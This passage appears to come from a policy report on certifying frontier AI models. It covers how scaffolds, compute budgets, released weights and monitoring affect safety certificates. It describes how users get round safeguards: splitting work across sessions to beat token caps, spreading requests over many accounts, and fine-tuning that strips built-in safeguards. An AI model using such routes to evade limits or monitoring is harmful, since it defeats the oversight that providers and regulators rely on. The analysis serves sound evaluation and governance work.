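Best-case tests can also involve help that a product wouldn't have. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that people step in when an agent runs into a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block bots) or a server failure, since these obstacles have little to do with the capability being tested. This makes sense for finding an upper limit, but the result won't show how often the agent succeeds unaided. The paper adds that benchmarks leave out many of the complications of real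 work, so a high score can also overstate what a product will do.

Gundlach and colleagues give similar advice for leaderboards. To predict ordinary performance, testers should use the scaffold that people will use, and to find the maximum, they should try several scaffolds and take the best result. A regulator may need both results, one to decide how securely to keep the model and the other to decide whether a particular product is acceptable. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise recommends evaluating safety according to an agent's tools and the harm it could do, rather than as a fixed property of the model.

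A restricted product deserves a lower risk rating only if its restrictions hold. A user can partly get around a cap of 2.5 million tokens per session, for example, by saving the model's notes and code and continuing in a new session. Twenty sessions might then achieve much of what a single run with 50 million tokens would.

### Hosted models and released weights

The provider of a hosted model controls the servers it runs on, so it can limit each customer's tokens, decide which tools to offer, block suspicious requests and suspend accounts. If someone discovers a dangerous scaffold, the provider can tighten these limits or withdraw the model. It can therefore reduce the number of setups a certificate has to cover, even after release. This is why Davidson and colleagues describe access through a provider's interface as reversible.

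However, the provider has only partial control. It sees the prompts a customer sends, but the scaffold often runs on the customer's computer and may send part of the work to other companies' models. Ansari also notes that a user can spread requests over many accounts, which would make per-account limits less effective.

Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor running models, verify what they are doing or enforce rules on them. Major providers already use technology that could support 15 of these, though the methods might not stop a determined attacker. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the models itself. These ratings are largely one person's judgment. A second person rated seven of the methods, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

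When a developer releases a model's weights, it gives up nearly all of this control. Users can run the model for as long as they can pay for the computation, put it in any scaffold and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning produces a new model M′, which the certificate does not cover. According to Ansari, fine-tuning also removes safeguards built into the model, though controls outside it, such as those of a cloud platform, can remain. No one can recall the copies, so the certificate would need to remain valid for scaffolds invented many years later.

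Barnett and Thiergart say that releasing a model's weights puts attackers on essentially the same footing as evaluators. Theft has the same effect, and they cite expert opinion that a determined state could already steal the weights of leading models. A certificate for a hosted model therefore also depends on the company's security.

The cost of running a model provides some protection. In his October report, Ord argues that free weights are less valuable to anyone serving many users if good performance requires a lot of test-time compute. But someone seeking help with a chemical weapon might need only a few answers and could spend heavily on each. More test-time compute would also let a wider range of models give those answers.

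Companies that rent out computers could watch for signs of misuse, such as a sudden increase in computation together with suspicious content. Goemans and colleagues consider this promising in theory but doubt that it would be legally and commercially practical at the necessary scale. Such monitoring would also miss people who run a small model on their own machines.

A certificate for a hosted model can be conditional on the provider's limits and on the provider's continued ability to enforce them. Released weights can be run without those limits, so the safety claim has to rest almost entirely on the test. The evaluator should therefore fine-tune the model, test it with a very large budget and leave a wider safety margin.

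### Repairs that keep the model as the certified object

A regulator could keep certifying models but change the certificate's contents and how long it lasts. The main proposals address different sources of uplift.

| Repair | Uplift it helps with | Uplift it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name the tested setup | Known scaffolds or tools left out of the test | Anything that users add later |
| Report a capability curve | Larger budgets in the tested scaffold | New scaffolds and other models |
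| Add a safety margin | Later improvements up to the size of the margin | Larger jumps, including from combinations nobody allowed for |
| Set an expiry date | Gradual improvement and falling prices | Sudden improvement before the date; released weights |
| Monitor after release | New scaffolds and combinations that become visible | Private scaffolds and use on private computers |

Certificates should routinely name the test setup, which takes little effort. Evaluators could certify that M stayed below D in a ReAct scaffold with a command line and 50 million tokens in September 2026, rather than that M is safe. A company that adds a second model could then see that the test didn't cover its system. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) proposes a card on which evaluators also record and justify the assumptions that lead from a score to a claim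 about capability. But naming the setup doesn't reduce the uplift, and an attacker can ignore the certificate.

A capability curve would show the regulator in the earlier example roughly where the models cross the 8-hour limit. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If these methods work, curves will cost much less to produce. But each curve still describes only one scaffold, and a better scaffold can raise a curve that had levelled off.

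A safety margin is the only one of these repairs that allows for scaffolds not yet invented, but its size is hard to choose. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for test-time compute, where researchers have begun to find regular trends, and harder for scaffolds. For restricted data, even the present effect is difficult to measure. Barnett and Thiergart add that a margin may give no warning. Developers often look for milder abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, but a better way of eliciting the model's capabilities could reveal both at once.

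**An expiry date** limits how long people rely on an old result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when the certificate is issued would cost $500 two years later. Many users could then afford a task that seemed unrealistically expensive during the test.

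That rate is too fast for a single certified model, because much of the saving comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation and would need their own certificates. Price is also a poor guide to when a certificate should expire if runs are already cheap, as in AISI's hacking exercises. How quickly people find better scaffolds matters more there, and automated searches can finish in days. Even a six-month certificate could be out of date for most of its life. When a certificate expires, a provider can restrict a hosted model until someone retests it, but can't restrict a model whose weights have been released.

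Monitoring can trigger a new test when something changes. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code repositories and social media for better techniques, and share information about attackers. Providers can also analyse customers' inputs and the model's outputs, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, and limit features or the frequency of requests. Monitoring should work fairly well for published scaffolds. It is much less likely to detect a private scaffold before someone uses it to cause harm, and a provider that sees only its own part of a pipeline may not recognise the danger.

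Together, these repairs would make a hosted model's certificate considerably more reliable, because the provider can act on what the monitoring finds. But they don't require anyone to test a new combination of models. For the few systems that greatly exceed the capability of the models inside them, Goemans and colleagues propose that the systems' providers run their own evaluations and that model developers explain what their tests covered. They acknowledge that it would be hard to identify those providers among so many.
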